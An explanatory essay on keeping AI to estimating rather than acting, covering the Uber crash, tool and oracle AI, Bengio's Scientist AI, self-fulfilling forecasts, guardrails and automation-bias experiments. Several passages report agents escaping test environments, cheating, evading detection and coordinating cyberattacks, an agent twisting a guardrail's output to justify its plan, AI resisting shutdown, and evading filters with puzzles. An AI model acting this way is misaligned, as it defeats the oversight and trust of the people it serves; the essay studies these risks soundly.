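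The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within the limits. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless, violent manoeuvres. The delay shows how gathering information can conflict with safety, since waiting could reveal that an alarm was false but let the car travel nearly 19 metres. The system then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

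Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash. When Uber ran the new version on the recorded sensor data, the software classified the woman correctly and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because the new version included several changes, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

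The classifications weren't the only cause of the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the six seconds before impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture.

### Driving systems trained end to end

The Uber system passed explicit labels from one module to the next, so investigators could find the step that discarded the woman's history. Many newer driving systems have no such step because engineers train them end to end, adjusting the whole neural network at once so that it turns camera images into a good path or good steering. Tesla moved its city driving software to this design in 2024.

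Such a network can pass along a faint sign of a pedestrian without having to classify it as a pedestrian or a bicycle, which could prevent the kind of failure that occurred in Tempe. But it doesn't necessarily contain a probability that anyone can read or a threshold that anyone set. How it weighs different mistakes depends on its training. If it learns by imitating human drivers, it picks up their trade-off between needless stops and collisions. If it learns from rewards and penalties, the engineers who set them choose the trade-off.

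Engineers can still estimate the threshold from outside by showing the car many unclear scenes and finding the point at which it starts to brake. If 1 in 50 scenes at that point contains a real pedestrian, the car behaves as if hitting someone were 49 times as bad as a needless stop. This would reveal a choice that nobody had written down. However, the method needs a great many scenes, and the result may differ at night or in rain.

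Some companies have added readable outputs. By late 2025, Waymo was describing a system that it trained end to end but that also listed objects and road features explicitly, with a separate layer to check the planned path. Nvidia released a driving model that writes out its reasoning alongside its path. Such outputs help engineers find mistakes, but the car's path may not depend on them. A network could show a pedestrian on the screen and still plan a path that doesn't account for them. Engineers can test for this by removing the pedestrian from a recorded scene and checking whether the path changes.

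The findings of Autor and colleagues don't necessarily count against end-to-end training. Their software learned better when its training left out how bad each kind of error would be, but it sorted images, a task where that can easily be considered at the end. A driving network has to learn which of thousands of details matter for the next few seconds, and training it on driving itself is one way to teach it that. In these systems, the line between estimating and choosing is no longer visible inside the software, though people can still draw a line around the software by controlling its inputs and limiting its outputs.

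### Separate controls for perception and participation

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) tested controls of this kind with an assistant called SpotMe, which monitors a person's screen, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity while they explore data. Every 15 seconds, a language model reviews the last 30 seconds, then stays silent, asks whether the person wants help, or helps directly.

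Users can switch off any source of information, and the software removes it before it reaches the model. They can separately limit what SpotMe may do, and the software enforces this limit on the model's output. These controls work even though the same model both interprets what the person is doing and chooses whether to speak.

Sixteen people used SpotMe to explore public data on fatal police use of force in the United States. At the end, nine kept all the sources on. Of those nine, five let SpotMe help directly, three wanted it to ask first, and one wanted it to stay silent but keep following the work so that it would already have the context when asked for help.

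This was one session of about 90 minutes on a researcher's computer. Everyone started with all the sources on and direct help allowed, so some people may have left the sources on because that was the default. The four who kept them on but restricted SpotMe's help are better evidence, because they did change one of the defaults.

SpotMe still made some choices even though its abilities were limited. Before seeing a log of its decisions, some participants took its silence for a delay, but the log showed that it had sometimes identified something useful to say and withheld it. One participant turned off its interpretations of the data because it felt risky to have AI "tell me what to think about these patterns." Another worried that its suggestions about where to look next could bias the search, although they only pointed to more information.

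The participant who wanted SpotMe to stay silent also wanted it to interrupt if they were completely misreading the data. To do this, SpotMe would have to estimate how likely the participant was to be wrong and how much the mistake mattered compared with an interruption. The car makes the same calculation when it chooses whether to brake.

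## Whether very capable AI can be kept to answering questions

Khan and colleagues let users limit what SpotMe could do without limiting what it could observe. Some researchers want similar limits on AI far more capable than any person, because they worry that it might pursue goals its developers never intended. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it stops running. If it could only answer questions, it would have fewer ways to resist, and people would still choose what to do with its answers.

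### Tool AI and oracle AI

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) proposed building very capable AI as "tool AI". Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a non-profit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, ask for another route or ignore the advice.

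An agent and a tool would both first calculate which action best achieves some result, such as the shortest journey. The agent would then carry out the action, while the tool would explain it to the user. Karnofsky noted that most software calculates and acts in separate steps, so programmers can leave out the second. He thought that a very capable AI that explained actions without carrying them out would be far safer than an agent and still extremely useful. It would also have no reason to trick anyone, because its instructions would not include bringing the result about.

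An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. People often imagine an oracle as an AI that has goals and must be confined by its developers, whereas Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI" would have no goals to restrain. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* nevertheless treated the tool as a kind of oracle that makes plans.

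A plan is a recommendation, and the user of a very capable planner may be unable to judge it. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan may also involve letting the AI act. If a charity asks how best to raise money with the resources it has, the AI may be the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it run the campaign. The AI could suggest this without wanting freedom, simply because it is good at ranking plans. The charity can refuse, but it then has to settle for a worse plan.

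### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would take a question and a possible answer and return only the probability that the answer is true. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data and weight them by their simplicity and their fit to the data. Another part would average the theories' predictions. If two equally likely theories gave a drug a 20% and a 0% chance of causing harm, the system would report 10%. A system trained in the ordinary way might settle on the theory that predicts no harm and report 0%.

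They argue that an AI needs three things to be dangerous in the way they fear: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have little ability to affect the world and no goals. They count a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Even an image classifier has a preference in this sense if its developers give one category extra weight in training. By that standard, the pneumonia software that Autor and colleagues trained with 99-to-1 weights had a preference, which their later adjustment removed.

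An AI system could acquire goals through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for the results of its actions, or through imitation. A language model learns to predict text written by people who had goals, so it can behave as if it had those goals too. This is a difficulty for Karnofsky's view, because a program can pick up goal-seeking behaviour even though nobody programmed it to maximise anything.

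To avoid imitation, the training data would separate the fact that someone made a claim from the claim itself. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth is accelerating upward. The system would have to explain why the society said so, and would assign a separate probability to whether the Earth is accelerating upward. The system would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. Hidden instructions would make a theory longer, and the system would halve a theory's starting probability for every extra bit of length, so ten extra bits would make that probability 1,024 times smaller.

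### The safety argument of 2026

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop this design. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that it has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

The main result so far is mathematical and comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper requires that developers never reward, rank or select a version of the system because of what its answers caused. If people act on an answer, the developers can record what happens as data for a later version, but they can't use it to improve the current one.

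Under this and other assumptions, they proved a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training score, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

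The paper argues that R is tiny because a predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes to cause the kind of disaster it considers. To help with a 50-step plot, for example, the predictor would have to rate every step as safe. The paper also argues that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure either number, and the limit offers little assurance if training favours dangerous predictors for some reason nobody has noticed.

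The proof also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. The paper sets requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data but gives no finished method for doing so. LawZero has a design and a theorem that depends on untested assumptions, but it is still far from having a trained system shown to be safe.

### The commercial pressure to build agents

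In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay written mostly before large language models came into wide use, Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents, partly because agents are more useful. People who ask for directions want to arrive, and would be happier if the car drove them there.

Waiting for a person also becomes a bigger disadvantage as the AI gets faster. Suppose a person takes up half the time a trading firm needs to make a decision. Even an infinitely fast AI could then only double the firm's speed. In general, if people take up a share h of the original time, the firm can become at most 1/h times as fast while it keeps them, and a rival without them has no such limit. People may also stop improving the decisions. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, strong players once won by choosing well among the computer's moves. By around 2007, Gwern says, the games were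 increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This prediction has largely come true. In late 2026, the leading models routinely work as agents that write and run code, search the web and use other software. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that companies build agents because users want them and they make business sense.

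Agents won't necessarily take over every task. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow their adoption, and a hospital may pay for a slower system if mistakes are expensive. The argument is also about what companies will choose to build, so it doesn't rule out building capable AI that doesn't act. If the argument is right, developers who want safe non-acting AI can't rely on the market to choose it, and will need laws or agreements between companies.

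### Whether acting improves inference

Gwern's other argument would apply even if people wanted an AI only to answer questions. A system that chooses what to look at and what to compute can learn more from the same effort. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 doses of a chemical, ordered by strength, and wants to find the weakest toxic one. It can do so in ten tests by repeatedly testing the middle remaining dose and discarding the half that can't contain the answer. Ten tests at random doses would typically leave more than 100 candidates.

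AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, began by learning to predict human moves but surpassed people only after playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good at answering as the best tool, provided it learns when not to act.

Recent progress supports much of this. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, leading models have worked through many intermediate steps before answering hard questions, and developers use reinforcement learning to teach them which steps help. Agents can also look up missing facts and run programs to check calculations.

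But Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include directing attention to one part of an image or thinking for longer about a proof. Neither requires access to outside systems, and AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer. A developer could therefore get some of these gains from a system that never acts outside its own computation. Language models still learn much of what they know by predicting a fixed collection of text. The gains that need outside action come from collecting new facts, as in laboratory experiments.

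For that case, Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could propose experiments based on how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty, and people would carry them out. In the laboratory example, it would suggest testing the middle dose first. This keeps the benefit of choosing data without rewarding the AI for changing anything in the world, but people are slow, so the commercial argument applies again. In 2025 they acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on small, specialised theories. Nobody has shown that such a system can match the agents companies now sell.

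### Self-fulfilling predictions

An AI that never acts can still change the world through the people who act on its answers. A navigation app that sends thousands of drivers down the same side street causes a traffic jam there, even though it doesn't steer any cars. When an AI makes forecasts, people's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome, which can make it unclear what the right forecast is.

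Suppose an AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, in which so many depositors withdraw their money that the bank fails. Depositors ignore any forecast below 20%, and the chance of a run is then 5%. A forecast of 20% or more frightens them, and the chance rises to 90%. A forecast of 40% would be wrong, because publishing it would make the chance 90%. But a forecast of 5% would be right, and so would one of 90%. In symbols, a published forecast q is consistent if

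q = P(run | the AI publishes q)

Here two forecasts are consistent, and one of them probably destroys the bank.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't reliably lead to the better forecast. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with a run counted as 1 and no run as 0. A consistent forecast with probability q has an average penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% one. But if frightened depositors made a run 99% likely, a forecast of 99% would have an average penalty of only about 0.01. An AI trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts could then learn to cause bank runs, even though nobody gave it a goal concerning banks.

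The ban on training an AI on the consequences of its answers addresses this directly, because the AI would never get credit for a run that it caused. But the ban would also stop developers from releasing several versions and keeping whichever forecast real events best, which is an obvious way to choose a forecaster.

The ban doesn't determine which forecast to publish. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. In the example above, this gives 5%, which is also safe to publish. But suppose another bank has a 30% chance of a run if there is no forecast or the forecast is below 20%. A forecast of 20% or more would lead the government to guarantee the bank's deposits, which would cut the chance to 2%. No published forecast could then be right. Publishing 30% would be best, although that forecast would turn out far too high.

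Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to the ordinary software around the predictor, which would follow written rules that people can audit. If several forecasts are consistent, the software could pick the one that leads to the least harm, which for the first bank is 5%. If no forecast is consistent, they suggest the software could publish the one that comes closest. For the second bank, that would be just under 20%, about 10 points too low, and the chance of a run would remain at 30%. A rule based only on accuracy would therefore miss the chance to save the bank.

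*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests another approach, in which the AI answers with a set of probabilities instead of picking one. This avoids an arbitrary choice between 5% and 90%. But depositors would react to the set too, so the calculation has to include its effect on them.

These remedies all make the choice easier to see, but someone still has to make it. Even if the predictor only provides information, whoever decides what to publish may be deciding whether the bank survives. Most questions are much easier because the answer doesn't affect what it describes, just as a forecast of rain doesn't change the weather.

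The wording of an answer can also influence people, as experiments on AI persuasion have found. Stuart Armstrong, one of the philosophers who analysed oracles, warned that a tool's summary might omit a plan's main drawback or make the plan sound as attractive as possible. A system that returns only a probability has less room to do this than one that writes a paragraph.

### Using a predictor to check agents

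Defenders of non-acting AI can make their case even if companies also build agents. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to do so whether or not it is wise, and want Scientist AI to check what the agents do. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and how uncertain they are, before the agent can proceed. The paper treats this check as one layer of protection alongside independent verification and other controls.

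In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives an output with the odds if it withholds it. If the chance of harm is 1% with the patch and 0.1% without it, the patch raises the odds about tenfold, and a guardrail with a fivefold limit would block it. The comparison is useful because refusing can also be dangerous. If the patch fixed a serious security flaw, the chance of harm without it might be 5%, and the guardrail would let it through.

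A guardrail that blocks actions automatically makes decisions as well as providing information, because it chooses whether to allow or refuse each action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a case that suggests why designers might want this. An agent handling an appeal to restore a video had chosen to file a dispute, and consulted a risk predictor called SafePred. The predictor returned a risk of zero, along with a request for a safer next action. The agent took the zero as proof that it had met all the conditions for filing, and filed the dispute. Because the choice was still the agent's, it could use the forecast to justify what it had already planned. This is only one case, and a guardrail that could block the action would also have allowed it if its risk estimate was zero.

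*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a deeper objection by proving that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. A user could, for example, hide a request inside a puzzle that the AI can solve but the filter, with less computing power, can't. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards. The paper questions why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guard is that capable.

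The objection has a reasonable answer when a company already has an agent and wants to make it safer, because a predictor may judge a plan well without being quick at producing one. The objection is stronger for anyone starting from scratch. It also means that guardrails have to improve as fast as agents do, and far more companies are working on agents than on guardrails.

### What limits on action can prevent

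The simplest defence of restricting AI to answering questions is that it can reduce harm even if the AI still has some influence. Bengio's September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents broke out of their test environments to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks. An AI that could only return probabilities couldn't have done any of this by itself. It could still have given someone bad or dangerous advice, but that person would have had to believe and act on it, and might have noticed a problem first.

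Restricting an AI to answering questions is a safeguard only while people keep it from acting. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could write a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer and reports the result in the next question. Scientist AI would still only be answering questions, but together with the program it would form an agent. Karnofsky's separation between calculating an action and carrying it out has the same weakness, because programmers can add the second step as easily as they can leave it out. A company that runs the AI on its own computers can watch for such programs and block them, but it can't block programs that use a copy of the model elsewhere.

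## Whether people do better with information or with recommendations

Keeping an AI from acting protects people only if they catch some of its mistakes before acting on them. Experiments can test whether people catch more mistakes when a machine describes the situation than when it recommends an action. The most useful experiments keep the task the same and change only what the machine displays.

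### Status displays and command displays

Crocoll and Coury (1990) ran an early experiment, *Status or Recommendation*, in which participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. An imperfect aid showed some participants the aircraft's status, meaning what it was, and gave others a recommended action. The main result was that the aid's mistakes did more damage when they came as recommendations. Parasuraman and colleagues, who devised the four stages of automation, later cited this finding.

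Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested a similar difference with 27 pilots. Each flew 20 simulated landing approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice can make either the wings or the tailplane (the small wing at the back) stall, and the remedies are nearly opposite. A pilot generally lowers the nose and adds power for a wing stall, but pulls the nose up for a tailplane stall. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also recommended what to do.

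Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong. The loss was larger with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) attribute the loss mainly to pilots following the aid even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

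The status display was close to a command, because a trained pilot who reads "tailplane" knows the remedy. Yet the command display did more harm when it was wrong. Working out the remedy may have given pilots a moment to notice that the aircraft didn't feel right, though the experiment can't confirm this. Nine pilots per group is also too few to measure precisely how much worse commands are. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

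In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied the strength of the advice. Their 18 participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One aid only organised the relevant information. Three others helped with the choice, and the strongest named a single best option. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

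Correct help made people faster. When an aid that was usually right made a mistake, accuracy fell further with all three decision aids than with the information aid. But at 60% reliability, mistakes in the information also lowered accuracy. The advantage of information was therefore clearest when the aid was more reliable.

### Cues that point to a location

Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman (2002) compared the two kinds of help in *Effects of Information Automation and Decision-Aiding Cueing on Action Implementation in a Visual Search Task*. Their 24 participants searched a crowded display for a target and responded to it. A location cue marked where the target was likely to be, while a command cue displayed "fire" or "no fire". The cues were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. Location cues helped people where command cues did not.

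This looks like strong support for informing, but the two cues didn't carry the same amount of information, even when they were equally reliable. Suppose there are 20 objects on the screen and one is the target. Someone who checks them in random order examines 10.5 objects on average. A location cue that is right half the time raises the chance that the marked object is the target from 5% to 50%. If the person checks that object first and then searches the others, the average falls to six:

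0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 10) = 6

A "fire" cue that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss if firing is correct on half of the trials. Location cues are also easy to check, because a glance at the marked object shows whether the cue was right, while a person who doubts "no fire" has to search the whole display. So the result may depend less on whether each cue described or prescribed than on how much it narrowed the search and how easily people could check it.

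A wrong location cue can do more harm than the one wasted look expected from the same arithmetic, because people stop searching too early or keep looking near the wrong place. In another search experiment, participants wore head-mounted displays that showed an arrow pointing to the target, a small map with the target highlighted, or a picture of the target. The cue was always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture, but participants also followed the most effective cue most uncritically when it was wrong.

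These cues misled people by drawing their attention away from the target, even though none of them recommended anything. This is a particular danger in medicine. Software that highlights a harmless spot on a chest scan gives no advice about treatment, but it may lead a radiologist to spend less time on the part of the lung where the tumour is.

### When the aid stays silent

Missing information can also mislead people. In the first experiment of her NASA report *Automation*, Skitka gave 80 students a set of simplified flying tasks. They kept a symbol on a moving target, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended the response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and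 map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Overestimating the aid's reliability doesn't explain these errors, because they estimated that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

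Even so, students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. If people had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped improving their results once it failed on about 20 events in 100.

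Skitka's experiment had no group that received announcements without instructions, so it can't show how much of the harm the recommendations caused. But the missed events must have had another cause, because the aid recommended nothing when they occurred. Students had come to assume that nothing was happening when the aid was silent.

### Diagnosis, advice and action on one task

Manzey and colleagues compared aids at three stages on a single task. Their 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which could break down in nine ways. After an alarm, the student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and then control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Students also had two side tasks, one of which was recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

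One group worked without help, and each of the other three had a different aid:

1. The diagnosis aid named the cause of the fault and left the response to the student.
2. The advice aid also listed the actions to take.
3. The action aid carried out those actions itself once the student confirmed them.

For most faults, students could check a diagnosis by opening two to four readings. Each reading stayed visible for ten seconds after a click, so checking took effort that students could skip.

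All three aids improved students' performance and reduced their workload, by amounts that depended on how much each aid did. After losing the aid, only students who had used the action aid had trouble returning to manual control. However, students followed wrong diagnoses without enough checking at similar rates with all three aids. Advice seems to have made little difference to automation bias here, probably because the diagnosis already determined most of what the student had to do.

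In earlier experiments with the same simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of them hadn't opened the readings that would have exposed it. A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues found that some people accepted a wrong diagnosis because they saw the contradictory readings and dismissed them, while others opened the readings without taking in what they showed. Displaying the evidence may therefore not be enough, and a log would record that everyone in this last group had checked it.

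People who had seen the aid make mistakes in training were less likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them, and a failure changed behaviour more than a run of correct answers did. Hospitals could therefore include deliberate errors when they train doctors on diagnostic software.

### The meta-analysis and its critical boundary

Experiments like these are small, so researchers have pooled them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe and defend their 2014 meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). An aid has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a given stage or also takes over a later stage. None of the experiments compared full automation of one stage with partial automation of a later one, a pair that would have been impossible to rank.

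The original experiments rarely reported how large their effects were. The meta-analysis therefore ranked the aids within each experiment, and gave two aids different ranks for performance only if the difference between them was statistically significant. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). Without ties, tau is

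(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ties change the denominator. In the life-support experiment, for example, the diagnosis and advice aids tied on performance after a breakdown, and the action aid did worse than both. The more automated aid therefore did worse in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is tied, which gives −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82.

The meta-analysis averaged these figures across experiments.

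| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −.242 |

As automation increased, routine performance improved, but performance after a breakdown and awareness of the situation got worse. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

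The trade-off looked steeper in the six experiments comparing aids that analyse information with aids that select an action, a divide Wickens and colleagues called a critical boundary. In those six, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers gave the usual explanation, that people who still choose actions stay aware of the situation.

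The second figure, −.90, is much less solid than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown. These were the life-support experiment and another from the same Berlin laboratory. The experiments on aircraft identification, icing and military targeting tested wrong advice, so they did not contribute to the figure. The two kinds of failure also call for different skills, since people have to do the job themselves after a breakdown but have to notice the error first when the advice is wrong.

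In the life-support experiment, students whose aid recommended actions handled the return to manual control as well as students whose aid only gave a diagnosis. Performance dropped one stage after the critical boundary, when the aid also carried out the actions. The experiment's tau of −0.82 reflects a real harm from automation, but it is weak evidence that the harm begins with recommendations.

Most of the 16 experiments on routine performance point the same way, so it is fairly safe to conclude that more automation usually helps while it works. The nine experiments on breakdowns support a general warning about failure, although only five found that more automation made things worse. The analysis can't show how much worse, because it gives a small significant difference the same ranks as a huge one. The researchers found the boundary after looking through several possible explanations, including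 training, expertise and the number of side tasks, so it needs testing on new data.

### Whether the pattern holds in complex work

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that these results come mostly from students doing simple tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. For routine performance, the four experiments had tau values of −.816, 0, 0 and 1. The three that measured situation awareness found no effect of automation on it. Only the pilots in the icing experiment clearly benefited from more automation.

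They also doubt that degrees of automation describe real workplaces. Several airlines once defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots, but dropped the levels because crews switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

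*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the predictions in a realistic setting. Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, with different amounts of help from a computerised system. The paper reported that as the degree of automation rose, the crews' situation awareness improved and they handled failures no worse.

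Wickens and colleagues made five criticisms:

1. **The aid never failed.** A valve in the plant did, while the computerised procedures kept working. A better aid could easily help a crew deal with a broken valve.
2. **The awareness test asked the wrong thing.** It asked which readings were important, which an experienced operator might know without having looked at them. It didn't ask whether the valve was open or closed.
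3. **The operators' own ratings told a different story.** They reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased.
4. **There were few crews.** With eight in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect.
5. **There was no measure of routine performance.** Without one, nobody can compare the benefit of automation with its cost.

The first criticism seems the most serious, because the disputed claim is about what happens when the aid goes wrong. The nuclear experiment shows that extra help need not reduce a crew's understanding of a plant, but it doesn't show what the crew would do if the computer gave them a wrong procedure. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of the five points and kept their conclusion that there is little evidence for the pattern in complex work.

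They have good grounds for saying that the evidence is missing. Even Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces. But missing evidence doesn't show that experts are immune, and the pilots misled by the icing display were professionals. A designer of control-room software can't rely on either side's prediction and would do better to test how crews respond when that software is wrong.

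The nuclear dispute is also only indirectly relevant to the choice between informing and recommending, because it was about how much of a written procedure the computer took over. When a procedure already specifies what to do in each situation, an operator has few actions to choose from, with or without automation.

### Evidence, arguments and verdicts from current AI

A language model gives designers more ways to inform people than a status light does, because it can give a verdict, explain it, quote sources for it, or argue both sides. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against the possibilities a person is considering and doesn't have to recommend one. A doctor who suspected sepsis could ask for the findings for and against it, then do the same for internal bleeding.

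The idea responds to a weakness in the usual design, where software gives an answer and explains it. The explanation makes the answer more persuasive, though it might seem to help people catch mistakes. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Adding sources made them rely less on the wrong answers, as did explanations that contradicted themselves.

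*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si and colleagues, 2024) more directly compared giving people a verdict, evidence, or arguments for both sides. Eighty people judged whether claims were true. Some read a language model's verdict and explanation, while others read passages retrieved by a search system. The two groups were about equally accurate, but those with the verdict were much faster. They also tended to follow the model when it was wrong. When the model instead argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, people over-relied on it less, but they were no more accurate than those who read the retrieved passages.

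The verdict therefore saved time but didn't make people more accurate than the evidence alone did, and it made them dependent on the model. People given both the passages and the model's explanation also did no better than people given only the passages. Perhaps they read the explanation first and then had less reason to study the passages. The result counts against the hope that showing the evidence beside a verdict makes the verdict safe.

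Evaluative AI has done somewhat better in the few tests that exist. *Towards the New XAI* (Le et al., 2024) compared it with a recommendation and with an explanation that left out the AI's answer. People who received evidence for and against each possibility made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. But they were also slightly more likely than people given a recommendation to reject the AI when it was right. In a hospital, rejecting a correct sepsis warning may harm the patient as much as accepting a false one.

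Arguments for both sides can also come from two AI systems. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI advisers or a discussion with one. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall, and it helped people with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics. But the single adviser, unlike an ordinary chatbot, had been assigned a side to argue, which could be the false one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate protects people from a misleading adviser than that debate helps them more than an honest verdict would.

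Giving people an explanation without a recommendation can also help them learn. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, had participants make choices about nutrition with simulated AI help. An explanation alone improved both their choices and their knowledge. Adding a recommendation still improved their choices but did not improve their knowledge, even when participants first had to choose for themselves.

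A recommendation doesn't always prevent learning, though. Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested an AI system that predicted what a person would probably choose and explained why its recommendation differed. Among 628 participants, these explanations improved people's own skill more than ordinary one-sided explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate.

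### Where the old boundary now falls

The experiments with language models didn't find the same difference between describing and prescribing. "This claim is false" describes the claim and recommends no action, yet people followed it much as the pilots followed commands. Both the verdict and the commands answered the question the person was supposed to answer. The fact-checkers only had to say whether the claim was true, so the verdict left them nothing to work out. A pilot who read "tailplane" still had to decide what to do, and that step may have protected some pilots.

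This would also explain why the diagnosis aid in the life-support experiment misled students about as often as the more automated aids did. Finding the cause was the hard part, and the aid had already done it. On this reading, a hospital that wants doctors to catch errors should be careful about software that first makes the judgment it is relying on them to make. If the doctor's main contribution is the diagnosis, hiding the recommended drug will do little good while the diagnosis stays on the screen.

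The explanation fits the results, but nobody designed these experiments to test it, and the tasks differ in many other ways. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, points out that researchers established the classic effects of automation with people trained for one limited task. Most were students with a few hours' practice, but even they knew what the aid was for and how it could fail. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash one day and a contract the next has had no such training, and Pak regards it as an open question whether these effects persist, grow or change for such users.

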